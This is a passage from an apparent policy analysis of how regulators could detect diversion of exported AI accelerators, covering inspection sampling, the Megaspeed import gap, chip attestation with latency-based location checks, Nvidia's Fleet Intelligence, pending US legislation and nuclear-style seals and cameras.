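All these figures assume unannounced visits. If the operator gets a week's notice and can return the servers in five days, the probability of catching the absence is zero, even over twelve such visits. With two days' notice, the operator could not return the servers in time and would escape detection only if it heard of the visit before removing them, so the probability falls only from 30/365 to 28/365.

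An owner can return moved servers before an inspection if the notice period is longer than the trip back. Servers across town can be back overnight, but servers in another country take longer because they have to clear customs. The proposal to have owners send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours relies on this difference. Avellar and Grunewald add that BIS could require an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, to make it harder for an owner to send the chip from somewhere it shouldn't be.

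Advance notice of an inspection can help an operator cheat even when the missing hardware will never be returned. The Super Micro defendants allegedly filled warehouses with replicas before a scheduled audit. They could hardly have done this if the auditors had arrived unannounced and started counting immediately.

The operator of a phantom data centre exploits timing differently, because they know when the acceptance inspection is over and can remove the servers afterwards. However carefully the inspectors work, they can't catch a removal that begins after they leave. But if the servers are removed for good 30 days after the first inspection, one unannounced visit on a random day in the year after that inspection has a 335/365, or 92 per cent, chance of finding an empty hall. The visit would probably come months too late to recover the chips, but it would identify the buyer before the next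 order.

Avellar and Grunewald envisage both scheduled and unannounced inspections, depending on the risk and on the operator's record. Unannounced inspections are hard to arrange across borders. An inspector from Washington may need a visa and the host government's consent, and if the application names the data centre, the operator may hear of the visit before the inspector travels.

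## Why does a clean result at one site not cover the others?

Even a well-timed surprise visit covers only one site. Inspectors who find all 500 servers at site A have seen none of the 750 that the hypothetical operator declares at sites B, C and D. They also don't know whether the operator has a fifth site that it never mentioned. Inspectors can cover the declared sites by sampling, because the operator's list gives an address for every declared server. A sample drawn from that list will never include an undeclared server, so inspectors need outside evidence to find one.

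A clean result at site A is also very weak evidence against deliberate diversion at the other three, because an operator who wants to sell forty servers will take them from the site it thinks inspectors are least likely to visit.

### How many servers to check

Suppose 25 of the 1,250 declared servers are missing. The inspectors pick servers at random from the whole list and ask to see each one. If they check *n* of the *N* servers, the chance that their sample leaves out any particular missing server is 1 − *n*/*N*. They fail only if the sample leaves out all *d* missing servers, and the chance of that is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting this equal to *b*, the risk of failure they are willing to accept, and solving for *n* gives the sample size:

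n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

The formula slightly overstates the number of checks needed, so inspectors who use it have at least the intended chance of detection. For a 95 per cent chance, *b* is 0.05.

| Servers missing out of 1,250 | Share of the fleet | Checks needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 1,188 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 564 |
| 25 | 2% | 142 |
| 40 | 3.2% | 91 |
| 125 | 10% | 30 |

Sampling can therefore find large losses with few checks, but it is very unlikely to find a single stolen server. If a tenth of the servers are missing, 30 checks are enough whether the operator has 1,250 servers or 12,500. But a thief who wants only 25 servers is much less likely to be caught in the larger fleet, where inspectors would need about 1,410 checks to have the same chance of noticing.

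The table assumes that inspectors recognise a bad unit when they check it. If they only read labels, they will count a replica as genuine, and the real detection probability will be lower than the table shows.

It also assumes that every server on the list had the same chance of selection. A sample of 142 spread in proportion to site size would include 57 servers at A, 43 at B, 28 at C and 14 at D. If all 25 missing servers belong at D, the 14 checks there still have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. If the inspectors instead make all their checks at A, they have no chance of finding one, even if they check all 500 servers there.

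Choosing the site by lottery helps only a little, because inspectors who examine everything at one of the four sites still have only a 25 per cent chance of picking D. They may still prefer to do a lot of work at one site, because getting there takes most of the time and money. Checking 14 servers at D could take a day of work, two flights and a visa.

### The same goods in two places

Visiting every site doesn't solve the problem if the operator can move hardware between visits. The classic example is the American salad oil fraud of 1963. Anthony "Tino" De Angelis ran Allied Crude Vegetable Oil Refining, which kept soybean oil in a group of tanks at Bayonne, New Jersey. A subsidiary of American Express issued receipts for the oil, and lenders accepted them as security for loans.

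Inspectors measured the depth of liquid in the tanks. Many tanks contained mostly water, with a layer of oil floating on top. Pipes connected the tanks, so workers could also pump oil from inspected tanks to ones the inspectors had not yet reached. When the company collapsed, lenders and others lost more than $150 million. By then the receipts covered more oil than government statistics recorded for the whole country, so anyone who had compared the two figures could have found the fraud without inspecting the tanks.

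The invented operator could do the same with a lorry. Suppose it has sold 40 of the 125 servers at site D. On Monday the inspectors count 500 servers at site A. On Tuesday night the operator drives 40 of them to D, where the inspectors count 125 on Wednesday. Each count is correct, but they add up to 625 servers, and the two sites hold only 585.

Auditors prevent this by counting everything at once, as they have long done with cash and securities, which are even easier to move between offices. Here, that would mean having a team at each of the operator's four sites on the same morning. Servers in transit that morning will be missing from every count, so the inspectors should also ask for the dispatch records and follow those servers to their destination.

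If four teams are not available, one team can record the serial number of every server at every site and look for duplicates. In the example, 40 numbers would appear at both A and D unless the operator had relabelled the servers in transit. Sampling is much less effective. If the team checks 20 random servers at A and 20 at D, the chance that any of the 40 relocated servers appears in both samples is only about 23 per cent.

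### Stock that is not on the list

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because it relied heavily on routine inspections of declared facilities, as Avellar and Grunewald note. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre where IAEA inspectors regularly verified declared material. The agency later adopted a "state-level approach", in which it uses a broad range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities to decide what to check. Avellar and Grunewald want export enforcement to take a similar approach.

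For AI hardware, the most useful outside information is often a record of what an operator received. Inspectors can use it to draw up a balance:

Unaccounted for = units imported − units exported again − units scrapped − units seen

Suppose the 1,300 servers in the earlier example all arrived, and the operator sent 30 back to the manufacturer, scrapped 10 and showed inspectors 1,250. That leaves 10 servers unaccounted for, even though every server on the operator's list was in its place.

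The balance doesn't show where the 10 servers are, but it gives the inspectors a specific question to put to the operator.

### Megaspeed's imports and what visitors saw

The best-known example of such a gap involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia accelerators to customers in Southeast Asia. In 2023 it split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (2026) reports that Nvidia approved the new company within four days, and that Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in the region.

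Public scrutiny began in October 2025 with The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. The newspaper's reporters found two employees at Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday. According to World Trade Scanner's summary of the investigation, Megaspeed had quickly bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions. A letter published by Senator Cotton's office cites the article's report that US officials had found export-controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

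Bloomberg reported a larger figure later that year. According to Crypto News Navigator's account of the findings, Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia GPUs worth at least $4.6 billion from 2023 to November 2025. The numbers came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by a company called Big Trade Data. They work out to about $34,000 per GPU, a plausible price for an accelerator and its share of a server, so the count and the value are consistent with each other.

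More than half of the GPUs, or over 68,000, belonged to Nvidia's newest line, Blackwell, and most of these had arrived more than six months earlier. But when Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres, they saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs. Even if that means 5,000, more than 63,000 were somewhere else.

Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Staff who walk through a data centre and see 5,000 working accelerators could truthfully say they found no evidence of diversion even if the other 63,000 were in China. The visits themselves raised no alarm. The question of diversion arose when somebody compared the number of GPUs that visitors had seen with the number that had entered the two countries.

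Tom's Hardware reports that US officials noticed a similar mismatch between Megaspeed's imports and the capacity of its disclosed data centres. Comparing capacity is useful because it doesn't depend on which rooms a visitor enters. A server with eight Blackwell GPUs draws about 14 kilowatts at full load, so 68,000 GPUs need roughly 119 megawatts for the servers alone. If an operator's known buildings can supply only a fraction of that, most of the hardware must be idle or elsewhere.

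### Why the gap is not proof

The same gap could have several innocent explanations. For example, the GPUs could have been in storage, since data centres often take longer to build than servers take to arrive. The boxes that US officials found in Malaysia are consistent with this, but equally consistent with a depot from which someone planned to ship the hardware on. A rental company earns nothing from accelerators in boxes, so six months is a long and expensive wait, though not unheard of.

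Some of the GPUs may have been running at sites that Nvidia's staff did not visit. Thairath Online names the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of Megaspeed's clients, and Alibaba could have been legally renting the GPUs at those sites.

The customs figures could be wrong too. If a shipment lands in Malaysia and then goes on to Indonesia, both countries may record it as an import, and anyone who adds the two totals will count it twice, as in the salad oil case. Double counting could explain part of a gap, but it could explain a gap of 63,000 only if nearly all the Blackwell GPUs were counted twice. Published summaries also disagree slightly about the period, with C4ADS dating the $4.6 billion to 2022–2025.

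Suppose an investigator starts by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance of large-scale diversion, and that a diverter would almost always show such a gap but only one in four honest, fast-growing operators would. By Bayes' rule, seeing the gap raises that chance to about 31 per cent. These inputs are invented, and an investigator who thinks such gaps are rarer among honest operators will get a higher figure. In either case, the sensible next step is to ask Megaspeed for an address and a serial number for every GPU.

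Export records are the obvious way to fill in the missing part of the balance, and a Malaysian investigation should use them. Malaysia is examining whether AI hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left for other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (November 2026). If Malaysian records show legal exports to, say, Indonesia, the gap will shrink, but if they show none, that will be weak evidence that the hardware stayed, because smugglers don't usually declare their exports. In trade records from 2023 to 2025, C4ADS found only 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or 0.3 per cent of Megaspeed's reported imports.

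### What has happened to Megaspeed since

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Bridge Data Centers, which is owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, removed it as a tenant during 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. An eviction makes earlier counts at a site almost useless because the hardware is moved elsewhere. It also gives inspectors an unusually good opportunity to record every serial number as the servers leave and again when they arrive at their new address.

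On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed said it had cooperated with US inspections. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that it has also hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. A census is the right way to fix a sampling problem. This one could resolve much of the uncertainty if the law firm counts every site on the same day, switches on the equipment and works from Nvidia's and the server makers' serial numbers instead of Megaspeed's own inventory, although the firm is working for the company it is checking.

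Later that month, without waiting for the result, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List. Organisations on the list need a licence to receive goods under US export controls, and BIS will presume that it should refuse licences for these seven. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the rule's reference to a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion and points out that the rule does not say any diversion occurred. A regulator can therefore act on an unexplained gap without proving where the hardware went. That protects against future diversion, but the listing adds little to the evidence about the 63,000 GPUs.

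Two days after the rule's publication date, Bloomberg reported on the Nvidia rack that a Shanghai company had pledged as collateral for a loan. The rack was at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data-centre site linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. TechSpot adds that a second company pledged a Blackwell server at the same site for another loan in late 2025. In 2024, Megaspeed had shown investors a rendering of this project to illustrate its largest data centre, which it said was in an unnamed country. The company that pledged the rack, Shanghai Shuoyao, overlaps considerably with Megaspeed and says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers.

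TechSpot says there is no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent Nvidia hardware to Shanghai. According to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026), Gigabyte, which made the Shanghai rack, said on 30 November that it was a licensed sample that went to Malaysia in late 2025. Nobody has confirmed how it got from there to China. The rack has 72 GPUs, about a thousandth of Megaspeed's reported Blackwell imports, so even a proven link to Megaspeed would explain almost none of the gap.

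The rack does show how little inspections of declared sites can reveal about other sites. An inspector could have spent all of 2026 in Malaysian data centres and passed every one without learning that the Shanghai site existed.

### Calling in chips at random

Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, described earlier, owners would send in randomly chosen accelerators, so BIS could check hardware from many sites without visiting them. Because BIS would draw the serial numbers from its own registry, it could ask for an accelerator that was missing from the operator's inventory.

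The sampling formula applies here too. If the invented operator has lost 25 servers, 200 of its 10,000 accelerators are gone, and BIS would have to call in 149 for a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one of the missing ones. That is more than three times the number of failed accelerators the operator replaces in a year. Five requests a year would add little to that number, but BIS would have less than a 10 per cent chance of detecting the loss.

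Return requests are far more efficient at detecting diversion on the scale that people suspect in Megaspeed's case. If 63,000 of its 68,000 Blackwell GPUs had gone to China, two random requests would have had a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If half the GPUs were gone, Megaspeed would have about one chance in a thousand of being able to produce ten chosen at random, so producing all ten would be strong evidence against diversion on that scale. Officials could therefore have learned more by requesting a handful of GPUs than by touring several data centres.

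To reduce disruption, BIS could keep spare accelerators and lend one to the owner while it examines the original, which it would send back afterward. Embassies and consulates would need secure storage, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Some hardware is awkward to send by post. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, each tray holds four Blackwell GPUs along with ordinary processors and liquid cooling, and the owner might have to send the whole tray. Each parcel would be worth well over $100,000 and would need insurance.

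Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, but a returned chip is weaker evidence of location than a visit. It shows that the owner could get the chip to the embassy within two days, not that the chip came from the declared building. A chip from an undeclared site across town would pass. A chip from Hong Kong, about four hours from Singapore by air, might also pass if the courier gets it through customs. The smuggler would first have to persuade a customer in China to shut down a server and give up one particular accelerator, which is probably the harder part.

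A missing parcel doesn't prove diversion either, because chips break and couriers lose things. Avellar and Grunewald would treat a failure to deliver as grounds for an investigation or an on-site inspection. Resale is a more serious problem. If the registered owner says it sold the chip to a reseller, BIS has to pursue the reseller, and a registry that includes sales outside the United States needs cooperation that resellers and foreign governments may not give.

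### How many inspections are possible

In 2023, BIS completed more than 1,500 end-use checks, its term for visits to foreign buyers, which was a record at the time. The checks covered all the kinds of goods it controls, not only AI chips, and some took place before the goods shipped.

That number looks small compared with the visits calculated above. If BIS used all 1,500 checks on data centres, it could make twelve surprise visits a year to each of 125 sites, with no checks left for any other kind of export. The hypothetical operator alone would need 48 checks a year.

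The checks also take substantial time on site. If a team needs half an hour to open a server, start it and get a signed reply, the 142 checks needed to detect 25 missing servers take 71 hours, or about nine working days. A simultaneous count at the four sites requires four teams, though only for a morning.

The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. That would help, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect it to close the gap between the bureau's resources and its work, so BIS will still have to choose which sites to visit.

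Comparing imports with declared capacity is a good way to choose where to inspect, because an analyst can do it from a desk for every large importer in a region. An honest company that has outgrown its buildings will sometimes show a large gap between the two. It can explain the gap by giving inspectors the address of the warehouse holding the surplus and letting them open any boxes they choose.

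## Can hardware report on itself between inspections?

BIS can make only a few visits to each site, but an accelerator that is switched on and online can answer a remote check every day. The check uses attestation, the signed reply that inspectors at site A could request in person. A verifier (the manufacturer, BIS or an auditor) can send these requests over a network to learn which chips are running, which firmware they loaded and roughly how far away they are.

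### What a signed reply proves

The details differ between products, but a typical exchange works like this:

1. During manufacture, the maker puts a different secret key in each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures, but only the secret key can produce them.
2. When the chip starts, it measures its firmware, which means calculating a short digest that would come out differently if anyone had altered the code.
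3. The verifier sends a challenge, an unpredictable number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the challenge and the measurements together and sends them back.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and confirms that the reply contains the right challenge.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with the maker's reference values, a list of the digests that approved firmware versions produce.

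The challenge prevents an operator from reusing an old reply, and the certificate prevents it from faking a reply from a chip that doesn't exist. If the measurements don't match the maker's reference values, someone may have tampered with the firmware, or the operator may have installed an update whose values the maker has not yet added.

A valid reply proves that the chip, or something else with its key if the key has been extracted, was running when the challenge arrived and that it reported approved firmware. The reply proves nothing about the other seven accelerators in the server, and checking the server's remaining parts requires a signed parts list from the factory. The measurements describe the firmware as it loaded, so they may not reveal tampering that happened while the chip was running. They also don't identify the AI model on the chip.

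Each reply, like an inspection, covers only one moment, but replies are easy enough to collect every day. Suppose the hypothetical operator lends out forty of its servers for 30 days. A single surprise visit that year would have about an 8 per cent chance of falling within the loan period. A verifier sending daily challenges would send 30 in that time, and if the servers were offline, their 320 accelerators would miss all of them. If the borrower put the servers online, the accelerators could still send valid replies from abroad, so the verifier also needs to know where a reply comes from.

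If a challenge arrives at noon every day, an operator can unplug a server at 12:01 and has almost 24 hours to bring it back. When challenges arrive at random times, the operator can't count on that gap. A gap of a few hours would be long enough to drive a server across town, but hardly long enough to lend it to a customer in another country.

### Working out distance from reply time

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms). The verifier can therefore calculate the greatest distance a reply could have come from:

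maximum distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a landmark (a trusted server at a known location) receives a signed reply 10 ms after sending a chip a challenge, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The verifier can subtract the time the chip needs to sign. If signing takes at least 4 ms, the signal travelled for at most 6 ms, and the limit falls to 600 km.

The calculation gives only a maximum distance because cables bend and routers delay traffic. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip by fibre between there and a landmark in Singapore takes at least 26 ms. A 10 ms reply rules out Hong Kong, but a 30 ms reply could come from Hong Kong or from Kuala Lumpur over a congested line. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply to reduce the effect of temporary congestion.

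Measuring from several landmarks narrows the area. Suppose a chip responds to landmarks in Singapore and Penang, about 600 km apart, in 4 ms each. It must be within 400 km of both, in a lens-shaped area about 200 km wide and 530 km long that includes Kuala Lumpur. That is good evidence that the chip is not in China. But the operator could still move servers between two sites in the same city without the verifier noticing, because the measurements don't show which building the chip is in.

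Avellar and Grunewald say a rudimentary version of this check already works on Nvidia's H100 chips. They report estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run a network of landmarks. Even the upper figure is only about the price of 42 servers at the $300,000 each assumed earlier. In their design, BIS periodically asks exporters or owners to start the exchange with the nearest landmark, and the requests should be as hard to predict as a surprise visit.

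Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, the same rating they give on-site inspections, but they also describe ways around it. An operator can slow its replies by sending them along a roundabout route, which makes the location less certain. It can also speed them up with private fibre or other fast connections.

Fast connections are a problem mainly for a verifier that assumes ordinary internet routes. If it has found that signals usually cover 100 km per ms, including detours and queues, it will place a chip that replies in 27 ms within 1,350 km, even though a direct private line could have carried the reply from Hong Kong. The verifier can avoid this mistake by using the physical limit on signal speed. The strict limit is the speed of light, about 300 km per ms, because radio signals travel through air nearly that fast. This makes the possible area larger, so a 10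 ms reply places the chip within 1,500 km.

An attacker who takes over a landmark can falsify the measurements directly. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry that ties each chip to a declared location, and many landmarks near places with a high risk of diversion. More landmarks would help most near borders. If a data centre is 100 km from the border of a prohibited country, the round trip from a landmark beside the data centre must take under 1 ms to show that the chip is on the permitted side, which leaves almost no time for signing or network delays.

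### What Nvidia offers

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that buyers monitored themselves carefully, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). That December the company announced an optional tracking service for data-centre GPUs. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

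Fleet Intelligence is becoming mandatory for some customers. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States. Nvidia said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that its staff would continue to visit customers' sites.

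Fleet Intelligence, whose software is open source, lets customers see where their GPUs are, monitor their health and check their integrity cryptographically, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the service estimates location from communication delays and telemetry (readings that servers send automatically).

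A signature would be much harder to fake than ordinary telemetry, because it depends on a key inside the chip and a server that Nvidia runs can time the reply. Ordinary telemetry passes through a machine that the operator controls. H100s already count their operations, memory accesses and power use, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these counters as the weakest basis for metering against a determined cheat, because Nvidia built them for debugging and software can access them.

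Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, while Megaspeed alone reportedly imported about 136,000. Until November, most of the covered GPUs presumably belonged to customers who had volunteered, which smugglers are unlikely to do. The new requirement is more useful because it applies to companies in Megaspeed's line of business. It does not apply to the universities that C4ADS identified as one route into China, or to buyers who get GPUs from a reseller and never install the software.

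The announcement's section on Fleet Intelligence gives no reporting interval and no penalty for a GPU that stops reporting. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in but declined to say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

### What US law requires

BIS's most recent chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the main changes, which include new licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. None of the listed changes would make chips report their location.

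The rule also requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that the supplier knows will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. A chip can therefore respond correctly to every challenge from an approved building in Malaysia while its operator breaks the rules by renting it to such a company.

Congress has been considering a location requirement since May 2025, when lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. By mid-November it was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the annual defence authorisation act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators expected to release the authorisation act's final text in December.

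The Chip Security Act is weaker than its reputation suggests. The wording that Avellar and Grunewald quote would require chips to have "mechanisms that implement location verification". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which would instead require a "chip security mechanism" that enables reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the product, "to the maximum extent practicable". The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose this requirement.

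The committee's definition of a chip security mechanism includes periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, reads the bill as allowing Commerce to choose one mechanism from about four, including audits and checks that use a chip's reply time to estimate its location. On that reading, Commerce could choose audits alone, and no chip would ever have to answer a challenge. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because operators can move hardware before an audit they can predict. Under the bill, Commerce could make audits random but wouldn't have to.

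The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence than Foster's recollection, because Nvidia can hardly call the method infeasible when it already uses communication delays to check the location of its customers' GPUs. "Untested" is still partly fair, because no public trial seems to have tested the method against an operator trying to cheat.

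Opponents also worry that the requirement would reduce American companies' exports. Three firms, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, argued in a letter to congressional leaders that more reliable verification would instead speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC News report. The firms develop location-tracking technology and acknowledged that they would benefit.

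One reseller's experience gives the three firms some support. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new BIS rule was "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed screening. But the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped those customers get approval.

Chinese officials object for a different reason. They have warned Nvidia against adding tracking features and raised the possibility of back doors. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that Nvidia says its service contains no kill switch. A location check doesn't need one, since the chip only has to sign a number. Avellar and Grunewald also propose limiting the connection between the code that answers landmarks and the rest of the chip. Customers can read Fleet Intelligence's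 published code to see what it sends, but that code doesn't show what the chip's firmware does, and any code that accepts messages from outside may contain a flaw. Even without a kill switch, a foreign government might reasonably dislike an American company holding health and performance data from that country's data centres.

### When a chip doesn't answer

A chip can't respond to the location check if it is switched off, in a crate or disconnected from the network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check therefore can't detect diversion between export and installation. Much of the alleged Super Micro smuggling happened at that stage, when the servers were in boxes and nobody would have expected them to respond.

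Once a chip is in use, silence is more informative, although it has many possible causes.

| Cause | What the verifier sees | Evidence that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator fails | One chip stops; the other seven in the server still answer | The manufacturer's record of the warranty return |
| A network fault | A whole rack or site stops at once and soon comes back | The internet provider's outage record |
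| The operator puts servers in storage | Whole servers stop for months | An inspector opens the crates and switches a server on |
| The operator sells servers legally | Whole servers stop, or answer from somewhere new | The buyer shows the servers to an inspector |
| Someone diverts servers | Whole servers stop, perhaps for good | The servers are missing when an inspector asks for them |

The last three causes can look identical to a remote observer. Suppose that in a given year one server in a thousand is diverted to a prohibited country and never responds again, while 1 per cent of the others stop responding for a month because of repairs or storage. By Bayes' rule, a server that has been silent for a month has about a 9 per cent chance of having been diverted. That is roughly ninety times the starting figure and easily justifies a visit, though the most likely explanation is still innocent.

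Even so, daily challenges would be very useful against phantom data centres, where a surprise visit would probably come months too late. The verifier would know within a day or two if a whole hall had stopped responding, and an inspector might arrive while some of the hardware was still in the country.

Better counters could show what a chip did while it was not reporting. If a chip kept a signed count of its operations that nobody could reset, and the count rose sharply during a month when the chip was supposedly in a crate, the operator would have to explain the increase. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes reliable counters of this kind as mechanisms that still need research. The survey cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another four years to get them into enough chips.

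### Keys, registers and trust in the maker

The verifier challenges only the chips in its register. Like an inspector's checklist, the register should therefore come from the manufacturer's sales records, not the operator's inventory. Even that register would not help with chips from companies that don't take part, or with older chips that can't sign a reply.

All of this depends on Nvidia, which puts the keys in its chips, decides which firmware counts as approved and, in its own service, runs the servers that time the replies. Nvidia also earns money from the exports that the replies are supposed to help control. BIS could reduce this dependence by running its own landmarks and sending its own challenges, but it would still need Nvidia to identify the keys that belong to genuine chips.

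Attestation also depends on the secret keys staying secret. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated some attestation systems, and Intel and AMD, two of the makers affected, responded that such attacks fall outside the threats their products are meant to withstand. That may satisfy a customer who rents computing power from a reputable cloud company and worries about hackers, but it is much less reassuring for enforcing export controls, where the suspect owns the building and can spend months alone with the chips.

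Someone who obtained a chip's key could answer its challenges from an ordinary computer next to a landmark while the chip was in another country. Each key works for only one chip, so hiding the absence of forty servers with eight chips each would take 320 keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident, as nuclear safeguards do, because preventing it entirely is unrealistic. By that standard, attestation needs a physical check that can show whether someone has opened the machine.

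### If 9,900 of 10,000 accelerators answer

Suppose all of the invented operator's 10,000 accelerators are in the manufacturer's register, and 9,900 of them return valid, fast replies every day. Unless someone has extracted their keys, those 9,900 are genuine, switched on, running approved firmware and within range of the landmarks. No on-site inspection described so far comes close to checking 99 per cent of the fleet every day.

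The replies don't show that the accelerators are at their declared sites. If all four sites are in one region, an operator could move forty servers from site A to site D without slowing their replies. A verifier that needs to know which building the servers are in still has to send someone to look, or ask the internet provider which address the traffic came from.

The verifier should next check whether the same 100 accelerators fail to respond every day. If each accelerator independently had a 1 per cent chance of missing any given daily challenge, about 100 would miss that day's challenge, but only about one would miss two days in a row. The operator would have little to explain in that case. If the same 100 miss every challenge for two weeks, chance is not a plausible explanation.

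Ordinary failures wouldn't explain why these accelerators aren't reporting either. About 45 accelerators a year need replacing, and if each replacement takes two weeks, only about two are out of service at any time. Suppose four of the accelerators that aren't reporting are in different servers, and the other 96 are all the accelerators in twelve servers, which fill three neighbouring racks at site C. The four could have failed, but the twelve servers have lost their network connection, or somebody has switched them off or taken them away.

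An inspector can find out by going to those three racks and asking for the twelve servers. If they are there, the inspector can switch them on and get the missing signatures on the spot. Without the replies to identify the twelve, inspectors would have to check about 276 of the 1,250 servers at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the twelve missing.

The replies would not reveal accelerators that are missing from the manufacturer's register. The operator could run another 2,000 chips from a different maker at another site, and the verifier would still receive 9,900 valid replies every day.

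## Can seals, cameras and resident inspectors keep an inspection's result valid?

A chip's signed reply can't show which building the chip is in or whether someone has opened its server. Inspectors can narrow both gaps by leaving behind safeguards such as a seal on each rack or a camera above the door. Nuclear inspectors have used seals and cameras for decades to maintain continuity of knowledge, which is their justified confidence that nothing has changed since the last inspection.

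### From a baseline to the next visit

The method starts with a thorough baseline check of what is there. In Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a training presentation from a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, this is the role of accountancy, which establishes that the material is present. Containment (mainly seals) and surveillance (mainly cameras) then ensure that nothing changes between inspections.

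Suppose inspectors test every server at the invented operator's site A in March. At half an hour each, the 500 servers take 250 hours. The inspectors then close and seal the 125 racks, which hold four servers each. When they return in June, they check the seals instead of the servers, which takes about four hours at two minutes a rack. If every seal and rack is intact, the March count still holds.

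Seals also make the timing of a visit much less important. A single surprise visit would probably miss a 30-day absence of forty servers, but with seals, an inspector who comes after the servers have returned can still find that somebody has opened ten racks. If the seals have an 80 per cent chance of revealing this, the inspector has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the removal, even if the visit is announced.

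According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, a 2011 guide to the nuclear agency's tools, a sealing system consists of a container, a fastening such as a metal wire, and the seal itself. Inspectors have to examine all three. Each seal has a unique identity, so inspectors can tell whether it is the one they attached. Seals provide no physical protection, but inspectors should be able to see if one has been broken.

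The IAEA's metal cap seal is simple and cheap, but an inspector has to remove it and take it to headquarters for examination. Inspectors can check other seals on the spot, including some that use a loop of optical fibre. These would suit a data centre better because the operator would get an answer the same day.

A camera has to cover the whole area of interest and take at least two pictures of any item being moved, so reviewers can tell which way it went. If it takes three minutes to wheel a server from its rack to the door, the camera must take a picture at least every 90 seconds. One of the IAEA's older cameras could store up to 150,000 images, enough for 156 days at that rate. Software picks out the images in which the scene changed, so reviewers don't have to look at them all.

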